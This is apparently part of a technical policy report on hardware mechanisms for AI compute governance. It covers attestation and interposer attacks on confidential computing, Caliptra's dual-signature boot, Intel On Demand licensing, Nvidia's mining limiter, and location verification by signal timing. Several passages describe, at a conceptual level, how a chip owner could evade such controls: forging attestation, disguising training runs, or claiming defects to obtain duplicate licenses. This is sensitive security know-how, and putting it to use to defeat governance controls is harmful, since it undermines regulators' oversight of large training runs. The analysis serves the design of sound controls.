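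For most cloud tenants, the exclusion is tolerable. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a great deal of business if customers caught it attaching interposers. These tenants also keep useful protection against other tenants, remote intruders and curious administrators. A tenant who fears the cloud company itself, or a government that can compel it, has good reason to follow ANSSI's advice and run its workloads elsewhere.

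The exclusion removes the protection that a rule meant to bind the owner needs. The company with 1,024 H100s can open a spare server and practice on it for months without being questioned. The main adversary Petrie considers, a secret project with a billion dollars, could build the interposer for a millionth of its budget. Keyholders should assume that such an owner can forge CPU attestation and read anything in a confidential virtual machine.

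### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to mix a fresh value into every write, as the older SGX did. Two "yes" votes written to the same address would then look different once encrypted. This is hard to do for a terabyte of memory without slowing the machine. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the encryption in existing CPUs, so owners would need new CPUs. Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

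Fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that detects changes to encrypted memory. Intel says the mode adds a 29-bit integrity value and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode should do little against an interposer that only reads memory, because repeated data still produces repeated ciphertext.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection between the CPU and its memory. Each memory module would have its own keys and a certificate, so the CPU could identify the module and authenticate the traffic between them. This should make tampering and replay much harder, but it requires new memory modules and new CPUs.

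Keyholders could tie each GPU to a particular CPU. For example, they could record at installation which Xeon is in the same server as GPU 612 and reject any other combination. The company could then no longer use an attestation report from another GPU. But it could still misuse the registered pair by signing a false report for a nonexistent virtual machine with the key stolen from that Xeon, and presenting it alongside a genuine report from GPU 612.

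Since TEE.fail, much of the practical work has gone into proving that a server is in a building where attackers cannot reach it. Intel's version is a signed statement that a particular CPU belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets this out in a draft standard. A tenant who rents from a large cloud company could use the statement to check that the server belongs to that company. AMD offers cloud companies a special attestation key that serves a similar purpose.

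*Mind the Gap* describes a system that combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data center operator. The system relies on a TPM, which is a separate security chip or a software version of one. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own and take 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report. In Sakurai's alternative, an organization signs the unique identifier of each of its CPUs, and the verifier compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This check adds about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. A stolen attestation key does not defeat the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the CPU it came from.

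All these methods assume that the organization vouching for the server is trustworthy. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to that organization's machines. In the 1,024-GPU case, Intel's statement that the servers belong to the company would be true, but the company is the party the keyholders want to restrain.

The keyholders could sign the identifiers themselves, since Sakurai's method does not require permission from Intel or AMD. They might endorse only servers in a building with their own guards and withdraw the endorsement of any server that is removed, though they would first have to notice the removal. Intel's software makes ownership statements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods.

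The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, already decides jointly which machines to trust. According to Sakurai, it keeps a shared register that links CPUs to physical locations. Members may visit a machine or attach a radio tag that shows tampering, and adding a machine to the register requires a majority vote. This resembles a three-of-five rule, though the alliance cannot control what an owner does with a machine outside the register.

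A single company could also make both processors. Nvidia sells its Grace CPU together with Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but the CPUs that Nertney and Mandakolathur list for confidential mode are all from Intel and AMD. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the rack-wide protection Nvidia has announced for Vera Rubin relies partly on NVLink-C2C, the direct connection between CPU and GPU. If Nvidia made each Vera CPU and Rubin GPU verify the other, a report taken from another machine should fail the check.

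This would not by itself stop an interposer. Vera also has to encrypt its memory in a way that hides repeated data, or keep the memory where a probe cannot easily reach it. Outside researchers have had little opportunity to test Arm processors like Vera. Sakurai had to use an emulator for Arm's TEE because no production hardware was available. Nvidia would also take over the role Intel or AMD plays now, so the company that signs the GPU's firmware would vouch for the CPU too.

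## Cloud companies' own AI chips and the Caliptra root of trust

Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies, so the company that signs an H100's firmware is usually not the one a rule would restrain. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design AI chips for their own data centers, so a single company can both sign the firmware and be subject to the rule. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia back Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that can require a second party to sign a chip's firmware.

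### One company in every role

If the 1,024 accelerators were TPUs on which Google trained its own models, Google would be their designer, owner, operator and tenant, and presumably the only company able to sign their firmware. It could install a three-of-five rule and, a week later, sign firmware without the rule.

Google may guard its signing keys very well, for example by requiring several employees to approve each signature. But this is an internal policy that Google can change without asking the keyholders, and they cannot tell from outside whether its staff followed it. With H100s, the keyholders could at least ask Nvidia not to sign firmware that lacks the rule.

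This concentration helps a government, which can send a single order to the company that designs, programs and runs the chips. Chips that stay in their designer's buildings are also hard to smuggle. But the government must enforce such an order through inspections and penalties, and the chips' own security adds little unless someone outside the company can check it.

If Google placed TPUs in a customer's building, the customer would operate and perhaps own them, but Google would keep the signing key. The customer would be in much the same position as the company with 1,024 H100s.

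### What outsiders can check

In the table, "presumably" marks an inference from who designs the chip, and "unclear" marks points on which public evidence is thin.

| Chip | Who signs the firmware | What an outsider can verify | Confidential computing for tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Presumably Google | The servers behind one Google service | Unclear for rented TPUs |
| Amazon Trainium | Presumably Amazon | The software image on the server; unclear for the chip itself | Isolation from Amazon's staff, enforced by Amazon's own hardware |
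| Microsoft Maia | Presumably Microsoft | Unclear | Reported as a capability of the first version; unclear whether any tenant can use it |
| Meta MTIA | Presumably Meta | Unclear | Meta uses the chips for its own services |
| AMD Instinct | AMD | Unclear | Unclear for the GPU; AMD's CPUs offer SEV-SNP |

Google announced Titan, a security chip of its own design, in 2017. Titan sits between a server's processor and the flash memory that stores its start-up firmware, and checks the firmware's signature before the processor can run it. It also has a key that identifies the machine to Google's other systems. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), an article on roots of trust in AI accelerators, refers to the "Titan-backed TPU v5p". This could mean that Titan checks the firmware inside the TPU, or only the firmware of the server around it.

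Titan mainly serves Google, which can withhold credentials from a machine with the wrong firmware. In November 2025, Google extended attestation to outsiders through Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs for features on Google's phones. The user's device checks the servers' attestation before it sends any data. The check is meant to keep Google's staff from seeing the data, but Google makes the TPUs and writes the software that the attestation covers.

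Amazon's Nitro system moves much of the work of running a cloud server onto separate cards with their own processors. A security chip on the main board protects the firmware, and a small program called a hypervisor divides the server among tenants. Amazon designed the system so that its staff cannot log in to a running server and read a tenant's memory. Servers with Trainium, Amazon's AI accelerator, also use Nitro. Nitro can also give tenants a signed document with hashes of their software image, apparently the kind that Nvidia's attestation service relies on.

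Amazon regards this isolation as confidential computing, but the tenant has to trust Amazon as both hardware maker and operator. To spy on a tenant's H100, a cloud company would need a chip maker's help, a software flaw or an interposer. With Trainium, Amazon could presumably spy on a tenant by signing different Nitro firmware. In 2024, Amazon announced plans for an encrypted path between Nitro and its Trainium2 chips. It is unclear how much of this customers can use, or whether Trainium can sign a report about its own firmware.

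Much of the evidence on Microsoft's Maia comes from conference talks. Slides by Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) include a diagram of the first version, the Maia 100, with a block labeled "Security Management". ServeTheHome's report on the same talk, *Microsoft Maia 100 AI Accelerator for Azure*, describes the chip as having confidential computing capabilities. But Microsoft first used Maia for its own services, such as Copilot, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024). In the undated slides for *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, marked the Maia 100 as "Internal" and showed confidential computing only on Nvidia's H100.

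Microsoft gave its most detailed talk on the second version, the Maia 200, in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers the chip's arithmetic, memory and networking at length but mentions neither attestation nor a confidential mode.

The servers around Maia have security chips of their own. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* introduced Hydra, a management controller developed with the chip maker Nuvoton. Microsoft uses Hydra's built-in root of trust to restrict access to the controller's firmware. The Azure Integrated HSM, another of these chips, lets programs use encryption keys without being able to read them, and Microsoft planned to install one in every new server.

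Microsoft argues that the HSM makes trust "verifiable rather than contractual", because customers and regulators can confirm that a server has approved hardware and firmware. That would be a real improvement for a customer worried about stolen keys. It is less useful to the keyholders, because Microsoft presumably decides what is approved, and a report on the HSM does not show what the accelerators in the same server are computing.

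Meta uses MTIA for its own services, so it has little commercial reason to let outsiders verify the chip. XPU.pub's *Hot Chips 2024 Roundup* (2024) found Meta more open than Microsoft about its chip's technical details, but a company can share those details without disclosing who can sign the chip's firmware.

AMD, like Nvidia, sells its GPUs to other companies. A security processor in AMD's Instinct GPUs checks that AMD signed the firmware. AMD's Venice server CPU adds "confidential I/O", according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*. This is presumably AMD's side of the direct encrypted path between CPU and GPU that Nvidia has announced for Blackwell. It is unclear whether Instinct GPUs support such a path.

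### Caliptra's keys and measurements

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chip designer builds into a larger chip, such as a CPU, GPU or storage controller. According to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Caliptra was developed because confidential computing requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy, but chip makers' roots of trust had inconsistent security properties.

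The Caliptra block is small enough that chip area is not a serious objection to including it. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), lists 1,640,145 logic gates in the full version, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. At roughly four transistors per gate, and excluding memory, that is about one twenty-thousandth of the 140 billion transistors in a Maia 200.

Version 1.0, from February 2024, gives a chip an identity and records what firmware it runs. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes how the chip derives a series of keys:

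1. The factory stores a random secret in the chip's fuses, scrambled so that only Caliptra's hardware can recover it. Caliptra derives the chip's permanent identity key from this secret, and the chip maker signs a certificate for the key.
2. After delivery, the owner can add a second secret. Caliptra combines the two and derives a local identity key. A thief who copied the factory secret during shipping cannot compute this key.
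3. Caliptra mixes in a hash of its first piece of firmware, the chip's security settings and a hash of the owner's public keys. This produces a third key.
4. The first piece of firmware adds a hash of the main firmware and derives a fourth key.

Each key signs the certificate for the next. As with the H100's attestation key, different firmware produces different keys.

If the keyholders' inspectors attended the installation of the 1,024 chips, they could record each chip's local identity key and later reject reports from any chip not on the list. The specification recommends that owners keep such a list, because Caliptra has no general service for revoking these keys' certificates.

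Operators and their tenants may soon have a more convenient, standard way to install their own certificates on a device. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced an October talk on it by engineers from Google and AMD. If the operator cooperated, a regulator could perhaps use the same method to depend less on the chip maker's certificates.

Caliptra also records firmware changes over time. It keeps a running hash, which it updates by hashing the old value together with each new measurement. If a chip starts with firmware version A, switches to B without restarting and then switches to C, the result differs from that of going straight from A to C, so an auditor with the log can tell that B ran. This improves on a report about a single moment, but the record begins again at every cold start and covers firmware and settings, not training runs.

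In version 1, Caliptra checks its own firmware but does not control how the rest of the chip starts. The other processors load their own firmware and send Caliptra the hashes. If the chip starts forbidden firmware this way, it should produce an accurate record of it, but the chip will still run.

### From reporting to control

Version 2.0 followed in April 2025 and 2.1 that autumn. Both offer a *subsystem mode*, in which Caliptra also controls the start-up of the surrounding chip. It compares each piece of firmware with a signed list of hashes and then sends a "go" signal. Designers can connect this signal to the chip's other processors so that those processors cannot run without it, although designers decide how to do this outside the Caliptra subsystem.

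A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that Caliptra 1.0 mainly relied on, so the new versions also check a *post-quantum* signature from each signer. This second signature uses mathematics that such computers are not known to break.

CHIPS Alliance (2025) also lists streaming boot and ownership transfer among the features of 2.1. In streaming boot, the server's management controller sends the firmware directly to the chip, so a chip whose stored firmware is damaged can recover. Ownership transfer lets a new owner take over the right to endorse firmware, for example after a secondhand sale.

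### A start-up that needs two signatures

Suppose each of the 1,024 accelerators contained Caliptra 2.1 in subsystem mode, and the company had burned a hash of its own public keys into the fuses. A cold start would go roughly as follows:

1. The server's management controller sends a firmware package in pieces of up to 256 bytes. The package contains the maker's and the owner's public keys, signatures from both, the code and a table with the code's hashes.
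2. Caliptra's start-up program, which is fixed in the silicon, hashes the list of the maker's keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses. It also makes sure that the key in use is on the list and that nobody has revoked it.
3. It hashes the owner's keys and compares the result with the value that the company burned in.
4. It verifies the maker's signatures and then the owner's. Each party provides an elliptic-curve and a post-quantum signature, so the package has four signatures from two parties.
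5. It hashes the code and compares the results with the signed table.
6. It compares the package's security version with the minimum in the fuses and rejects anything lower.
7. If all these checks succeed, Caliptra's firmware starts. It then checks the signed list of hashes for the rest of the chip and sends the go signal for each piece of firmware that matches.

The accelerator does not start unless both parties have signed. The H100, by contrast, needs only Nvidia's signature. Caliptra shows that a chip can require two independent signatures, and that four large companies consider this practical.

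### How this differs from m-of-n approval

The two-of-two rule requires approval from both the maker and the owner, so each has a veto and neither can stand in for the other. Under a three-of-five rule, by contrast, any three of the five keyholders would be enough.

The maker's list contains up to four elliptic-curve keys, but Caliptra uses only one at a time, so they don't act as a group of signers. The others are spares in case someone steals the first. Retiring a stolen key requires burning a fuse in each chip, which an owner who wanted to use that key would have no reason to do.

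A bigger difference is that the second signer is the chip's owner, the party that the keyholders want to restrain. The owner's signature protects the owner by preventing the maker from installing new firmware alone. If Microsoft built Caliptra into a Maia chip for its own data centers, it would probably hold both the maker's key and the owner's key.

The owner's fuses are also optional. If they are blank, Caliptra accepts a signature from whatever owner key comes with the package, so anyone can generate a key and provide the second signature. Attestation reports contain a hash of the key, so a verifier could still detect a wrong key.

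Finally, the two parties approve firmware, not training runs. One package can start all 1,024 chips as many times as the company likes. The approval lasts until someone changes the fuses in each chip, for example by raising the minimum version or revoking the maker's key. The maker can also disable the version check, because some servers manage rollback with a separate chip.

The keyholders could adapt the mechanism, however, because the check doesn't require the "owner" key to belong to the company that bought the chip. Before delivery, the maker could burn in a hash of the keyholders' joint key, and three of the five keyholders could then produce the owner's signature through a threshold scheme. New firmware would need approval from both the maker and three keyholders, so the maker could no longer remove a rule alone. The approved firmware could include the check on training runs.

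This would bring existing technology much closer to the three-of-five rule, but the company would have to give up control over the firmware of chips it had paid for. The keyholders' threshold scheme would have to produce the post-quantum signature too, and the keyholders would need to prevent an ownership transfer back to the company.

### Governance and outside review

According to the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra*, a committee of the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, decides major technical questions about the design by a three-quarters vote. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. Anyone can contribute, attend meetings or build the design into a chip under its open-source license.

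When all four companies vote, this works as a three-of-four rule for the blueprint, but not for the chips made from it. The members compete, so each has some reason to look for anything that secretly favors the others. But they all sell or run AI hardware, so they might agree to reject a feature that would let governments stop it, and governments and independent auditors have no vote.

The security company NCC Group reviewed Caliptra version 0.9 for Microsoft in August and September 2023. It examined the fixed start-up program and the two pieces of firmware that follow it, looking for ways to bypass the firmware checks, omit measurements or extract secrets. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the Caliptra team addressed before publication. These findings are a good argument for outside review, though they mostly concern a version that predates the subsystem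 mode. NCC Group did the work under the Open Compute Project's review program, which it also helped design.

Later versions have had more testing. Bryankel reports that independent companies use mathematical methods to check each release and that the project publishes its test programs and results. Flaws still get through, and NIST's *CVE-2026-11836 Detail* (2026) describes one in the procedure that opens a chip for debugging. The chip is supposed to accept only a signed token made for that particular device, but versions 2.0 and 2.1 could accept a token made for another device under the same authority.

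Caliptra's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 1.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs access to the service that signs the tokens. The flaw still matters for a three-of-five rule, because such a rule also has to bind each approval to a device. It affected some versions of the start-up program built into the silicon, and owners cannot update that program in chips they already have.

### Which products contain it

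SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported early on that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centers. Because both are such large customers, this requirement could make Caliptra nearly universal. In October 2025, Bryankel reported "broad adoption" since the first release but named no products.

There is much less evidence about particular chips. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its TCU, a family of chips that secure servers. Kelly (2025) lists Caliptra in Microsoft's security architecture, next to Azure Boost and the Integrated HSM. Neither example shows that an AI accelerator contains Caliptra, and as of late 2026 it is hard to identify one that demonstrably does. Nvidia and AMD help govern the project, but their current GPUs do not necessarily use it.

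OpenTitan, a separate open root of trust that Google helped develop, has a clearer record of deployment. Nuvoton manufactures the chip, and Chromebooks now on sale include it, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). An open design can therefore reach ordinary products, but a laptop's security chip has no control over a training cluster.

### What rivals can verify in an open design

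If the US and China were both among the five keyholders, neither would accept the other's assurance that a root of trust had no back door. With Caliptra, each country's engineers could read the circuit description and the firmware, run the published tests, and look for a secret key or an exception to the rules. Outsiders cannot do the same with an H100 because Nvidia encrypts its GPU firmware.

An auditor could also check which firmware a chip runs. Each Caliptra package includes an identifier for the exact version of the source code. The auditor could build the firmware from that source and compare its hash with the one in the chip's attestation report. This works only if building the same source always produces identical firmware and the maker has not added private code.

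The rest of the accelerator remains proprietary. Inspecting Caliptra would not reveal a hidden bypass in the circuit that receives its go signal, if there were one. The project's trademark rules require designers to use the subsystem unchanged, but let them decide how to connect it to the surrounding chip. The specification also excludes physical protections and the factory's handling of the design. It covers attacks that don't open the chip's package, such as disturbing the voltage, but not attacks that do.

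A published design also does not prove what the factory built. A maker could alter the circuit before production and still sign a valid certificate for the chip, and the altered chip could report the same hashes as an unaltered one. Attestation cannot show whether a chip was altered, because the chip itself produces the evidence and the company that may have altered it signs the certificate.

Inspectors could take chips apart and compare images of the circuit with the design, but this destroys the chips and is difficult because a modern chip's smallest features are far too small for an ordinary microscope. If the maker had altered the production templates, every chip would have the change, so one sample might be enough. Swapped chips would be much harder to find. If someone had replaced 10 of the 1,024 accelerators and inspectors destroyed 50 at random, they would have about a 40% chance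 of examining any of the ten.

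## Intel On Demand and other license-gated hardware

Caliptra controls which firmware a chip may start, but not what the chip computes afterward. Intel has sold server processors that start normally but keep some of their circuits off until the processor accepts a signed license made for that one chip. Intel first called the program Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. It is probably the closest precedent for an accelerator that runs only with approval.

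### The locked features

Intel introduced On Demand in January 2023 with its 4th-generation Xeon processors and continued it in the 5th generation. According to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), 36 of the 52 new models supported it, at prices from $624 to $10,710.

Most of the locked features were small helper circuits that take routine work off the processor's main cores. They compress and encrypt data, copy it between parts of the server, speed up database searches, and spread tasks over the cores. Intel also calls these circuits accelerators, but they are not chips for training AI models. A license could also unlock 512 GB of protected memory for SGX, the older Intel TEE that the WireTap attack later broke.

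According to Supermicro's *Intel Built-In Accelerators*, each processor came with zero to four of the built-in accelerators already enabled, and a license enabled more. The main cores never needed a license, so the server worked without one.

Under Intel's activation model, the customer paid once, either when ordering the server or later. The consumption model charged for use instead. Intel argued that this suited buyers who did not yet know whether their software would use the extra circuits.

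### One activation, step by step

Suppose each of the company's 128 GPU servers has two of these Xeons, and the company wants to unlock the data-copying circuit in one of them. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes what the customer does, and the Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes what passes between the server and the chip.

1. The company orders the feature and receives an authorization code by email. It then reads the processor's identity, a unique number that Intel calls the PPIN.
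2. It enters the code, the PPIN and the server's serial number on Lenovo's website, which generates an activation key, and downloads the key as a file.
3. The server writes an *authentication key certificate* to permanent memory in the processor. The processor will use this certificate to check licenses.
4. The server writes the *capability activation payload*, which is the license itself. It names the features to unlock and the PPIN of the processor they are for.
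5. The processor's hardware checks the payload against the certificate. If the payload is genuine, the hardware changes the processor's configuration.
6. The company cuts the server's power and starts it again, and the circuit comes on.

Lenovo's file presumably contains both the certificate and the payload, since the customer uploads only one file per activation. A license for one Xeon does not work on another. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists one error message for a key with the wrong PPIN and another for a key the processor already has.

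The processor also limits guessing. Intel engineer Box (2022), in *[PATCH 0/3] Intel Software Defined Silicon*, describes counters for failed certificates and failed payloads in the notes to the first Linux driver. When either counter reaches its limit, the customer has to switch the server off and on before trying again. These restarts would hardly slow a patient attacker, but guessing a modern digital signature is infeasible even without them.

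### What the processor records

The processor keeps two records that software can read. One, the *state certificate*, lists its licenses. The decoding software in *[PATCH V2 5/9] tools/arch/x86* (Box, 2022) shows each license's type, identifier and features, the PPIN it belongs to, and whether it is valid. It also shows a previous PPIN, which is useful when a customer moves a license to a replacement processor.

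The *meter certificate* records use with one counter for the time the processor has been powered on and a separate counter for each metered feature. In the format Intel (2022) published, all the counters are in units of one second by default. If the first counter rose by 86,400 in a day and the data-copying circuit's counter rose by 7,200, the customer would presumably pay for two hours of that circuit's use.

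A customer who pays by the hour has a reason to falsify the meter readings, so the processor can produce a signed report with hashes of the memory regions that hold the two certificates. The report uses the SPDM standard, as do Nvidia's attestation reports.

A regulator could use such a meter because its readings are accurate even if the owner is dishonest. But it counts seconds, not arithmetic operations, and does not record which program used the circuit. To enforce a limit like the EU's 10²⁵ operations, a meter on an AI accelerator would need to count operations, and it would still not distinguish one training run from another.

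### Could a license expire or be withdrawn?

One-time licenses appear to have been permanent. Intel's license format has no field for an expiry date, and Lenovo's sample report lists the expiry date as "N/A". The published interface has two commands that write to the processor and two that read from it, but none that deletes a license. Intel says the number of licenses on a processor "always goes up".

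Metered licenses are less clear. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* reports that, according to Intel, customers in the consumption model could turn features "on and off when needed". The flag that marks a license as valid suggests that a license can also become invalid, though Intel's format does not specify the cause. An Intel patent application by Bartfai-Walcott, Berent and colleagues mentions both activating and deactivating features, but companies patent many things they never sell.

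A customer might switch off a feature to save money, but the public documents describe no way for Intel to switch it off against the customer's wishes. If a customer stopped paying, Intel could perhaps have refused to serve them or gone to court, as any supplier can.

Lenovo's procedure for replacing a defective processor has the same gap. The customer enters the PPINs of the old and new processors and receives a key for the new one, but no step turns the features off in the old one. A customer who reported a working processor as defective might end up with two licensed chips, unless Intel or Lenovo had some other check. The sums involved probably did not justify a stricter procedure, but a false claim could be worth far more for an accelerator under a three-of-five rule.

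### What the keyholders could reuse

Intel On Demand has several properties that are useful for restraining a chip's owner. It shows that a chip maker can issue a separate license for each chip and deliver it through several hardware companies, and that the chip can check the license in the customer's building. The check needs no live connection to Intel, and the customer can carry the license file to the server by hand. A locked feature stays off if no license arrives, and a three-of-five rule needs this refusal by default.

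But Intel locks the wrong part of the chip for this purpose. The company with 1,024 H100s could leave all 256 of its Xeons unlicensed and still train its models, perhaps a little more slowly. To stop a training run, the lock would have to cover the accelerator's matrix-multiplication circuits, as it would under proposals for offline licensing of AI chips.

On Demand also had a single line of authority. Each processor's license memory holds a hash of one key, which belongs to the company that supplies the server. The keyholders could in principle take over that key with a threshold scheme, but they would also have to control the certificate from step 3, because whoever signs these certificates, presumably Intel, could approve a different license key.

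Renewal would be an obstacle, because On Demand requires a full restart after each new license. If licenses lasted only days, the restarts would be very disruptive for a cluster that works as one machine. The processor could also run out of room for new licenses. Box's software sets a maximum of 16 per processor, and Lenovo lists an error for a processor with too little memory left. Intel's interface includes warnings at 50, 75 and 90% of the number of updates the license memory can take. Intel designed On Demand for a customer who buys a few upgrades over the life of a server. A counter that each new license refills, as in Petrie's design, would suit the keyholders' purpose much better.

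On Demand's lock had to resist ordinary customers, not governments. A customer who broke it would save a license fee but risk a dispute with an important supplier, which is a weak motive for months of laboratory work. Intel's interface documents describe signatures and limits on failed attempts but no defenses against someone who disturbs the chip's voltage or edits its circuits. After the program faded, Killian, in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, hoped that someone would find a "jailbreak" for these processors, which suggests that nobody had published one. The lack of a published jailbreak would be only weak evidence that the lock was strong, since few people had much to gain from attacking it.

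### How the program ended

Customers and analysts disliked On Demand from the start because buyers paid for a processor that contained a circuit and then had to pay again to use it. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* compared the program to heated seats that BMW built into every car and then charged some drivers to turn on. ServeTheHome pointed out that Intel did not sell the locked processors at a discount. AMD, Intel's main rival, charged no such fees. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis told HPCwire that charging users for silicon was perhaps "not a winning strategy".

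According to TechSpot, Intel archived the public code repository for On Demand on November 10, 2025, so the files remain readable but Intel no longer updates them. Phoronix noticed this later and also found that Intel had removed most of its web pages about On Demand. Killian adds that Xeon 6, the next generation, lacks the feature.

Intel made no clear announcement that On Demand had ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* infers this from the archived repository, the lack of new software and the missing web pages. The inference is reasonable, but the archiving is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. It did not disable anything, because the repository held documents about the interface and the driver is part of Linux. On February 9, 2026, Intel reviewed a support page that still describes On Demand for 5th-generation Xeons.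 Intel may therefore have stopped developing the program while continuing to support existing customers.

The reasons On Demand ended are also partly guesswork. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* reports that large cloud companies had little interest in the fees but gives no source. Intel has not published how many licenses it sold.

### Upgrade cards, mainframes and a mining limiter

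Intel had tried something similar in 2010 with the Pentium G6951, a cheap processor for home computers. A $50 card carried a code that unlocked an extra megabyte of cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once (described in TechPowerUp's early coverage of the Xeon program). The reaction was hostile, and Intel soon dropped the idea.

For decades, IBM has delivered mainframes with more processors than the customer pays for and turned on the spare ones through license records. This is a large exception to TechRadar's conclusion that paying to unlock processor features has struggled in every part of the market. A bank can buy extra mainframe capacity permanently, or for a few days when it has an unusual amount of work. Temporary capacity comes with a time limit, so commercial hardware already has permissions that expire.

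IBM's customers seem to accept this because they get more computing power within hours, without a new machine. They also tend to have long contracts with IBM, which services the hardware. When temporary capacity ends, the mainframe keeps running at the capacity the customer has bought, whereas a three-of-five rule would require a machine that can stop working entirely.

Nvidia's mining limiter of 2021 is a less encouraging precedent. To slow down mining but not games, the card had to recognize mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. Programmers then adapted mining software to get around the detection. By August 2021 they had reached about 70% of full speed on later cards with the limiter, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that reached full speed.

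The mining limiter failed because users could change their programs until the card no longer treated them as mining, without stealing a signing key or opening a chip. On Demand avoided this problem because a circuit that is switched off stays off whatever program is running. A three-of-five approval rule that lets small jobs run freely falls between these two cases. If the chips have to detect large training runs, the company can try to disguise one, and it would have far more money at stake than the miners did. It would be safer to require approval once a chip exceeds a small allowance of computation, although a company with enough chips could still pool their allowances.

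### Would a legal mandate fare better?

On Demand's commercial failure is weak evidence about whether governments could require locks on AI accelerators. Intel's customers could avoid the licenses by buying from AMD or leaving the extra circuits off. A law that covered every chip maker would remove the first option, and a lock on the main computing circuits would remove the second. The most common complaint, that customers had to pay twice, would not apply if the licenses were free.

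Owners who could no longer avoid the lock by choosing another product would probably have a stronger reason to lobby against the law, buy chips from countries without one, or break the lock. The mining limiter suggests that capable programmers would help them once enough money was involved.

A mandate would also change the chip maker's incentives. Intel earned money from each license, so it had a reason to keep the lock working. A maker under a mandate would bear the cost of a feature that its customers dislike, and could be tempted to do no more than the law requires. Governments would then need outside testers, as well as penalties for a maker that released software like Nvidia's developer driver.

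A mandate would also have to cover what happens when the licensing service closes. Killian expects Intel to stop supporting On Demand eventually. The owner of a partly locked Xeon could then no longer unlock a few circuits but could keep using the rest of the chip. If an accelerator needed new approvals every few days, ending support would shut down every cluster that used it. The law would have to name someone to keep issuing approvals after a maker went bankrupt or ended support, and that party would need the keys before then.

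## Location verification

A company could escape a law requiring locks on accelerators by moving its GPUs to a country without such a law. Attestation would not reveal the move, because a GPU produces the same report in Texas as in Shenzhen. Smugglers already benefit from this gap. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls.

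*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends locating a chip by timing messages between it and trusted servers. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. GPS is a poor alternative because, according to the report, its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

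### How a timed message limits distance

A *landmark* is a trusted server in a known place. It sends a nonce to the GPU, which signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round trip with its own clock. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

distance in km ≤ 100 × round trip in milliseconds

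Signals on radio and laser links can travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A regulator worried about such links should replace the 100 with 150.

Suppose the company says its 1,024 H100s are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the strait from Singapore, where the regulator has a landmark, but it has really moved them to Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 km away. The table compares plausible round trips.

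| Situation | Round trip | Greatest distance in fiber | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Rules out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in Johor, normal traffic | 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| GPU in Johor, congested network | 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |
| GPU in Shenzhen, perfectly straight fiber | 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km | No |
| GPU in Shenzhen, ordinary internet route | 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

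The check can rule out a location but cannot confirm that the GPU is there. A reply after 2 milliseconds proves that the GPU is not in Shenzhen, while a reply after 30 could come from Shenzhen or from somewhere closer. Because congestion can only lengthen a trip, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design that builds on the IAPS report of the same name, proposes that each landmark send about 20 messages and keep the shortest time. That time limits the GPU to a circle around the landmark, and using several landmarks narrows its position to the area where their circles overlap.

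Landmarks also need to be close to the GPUs, because internet traffic can take long detours. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

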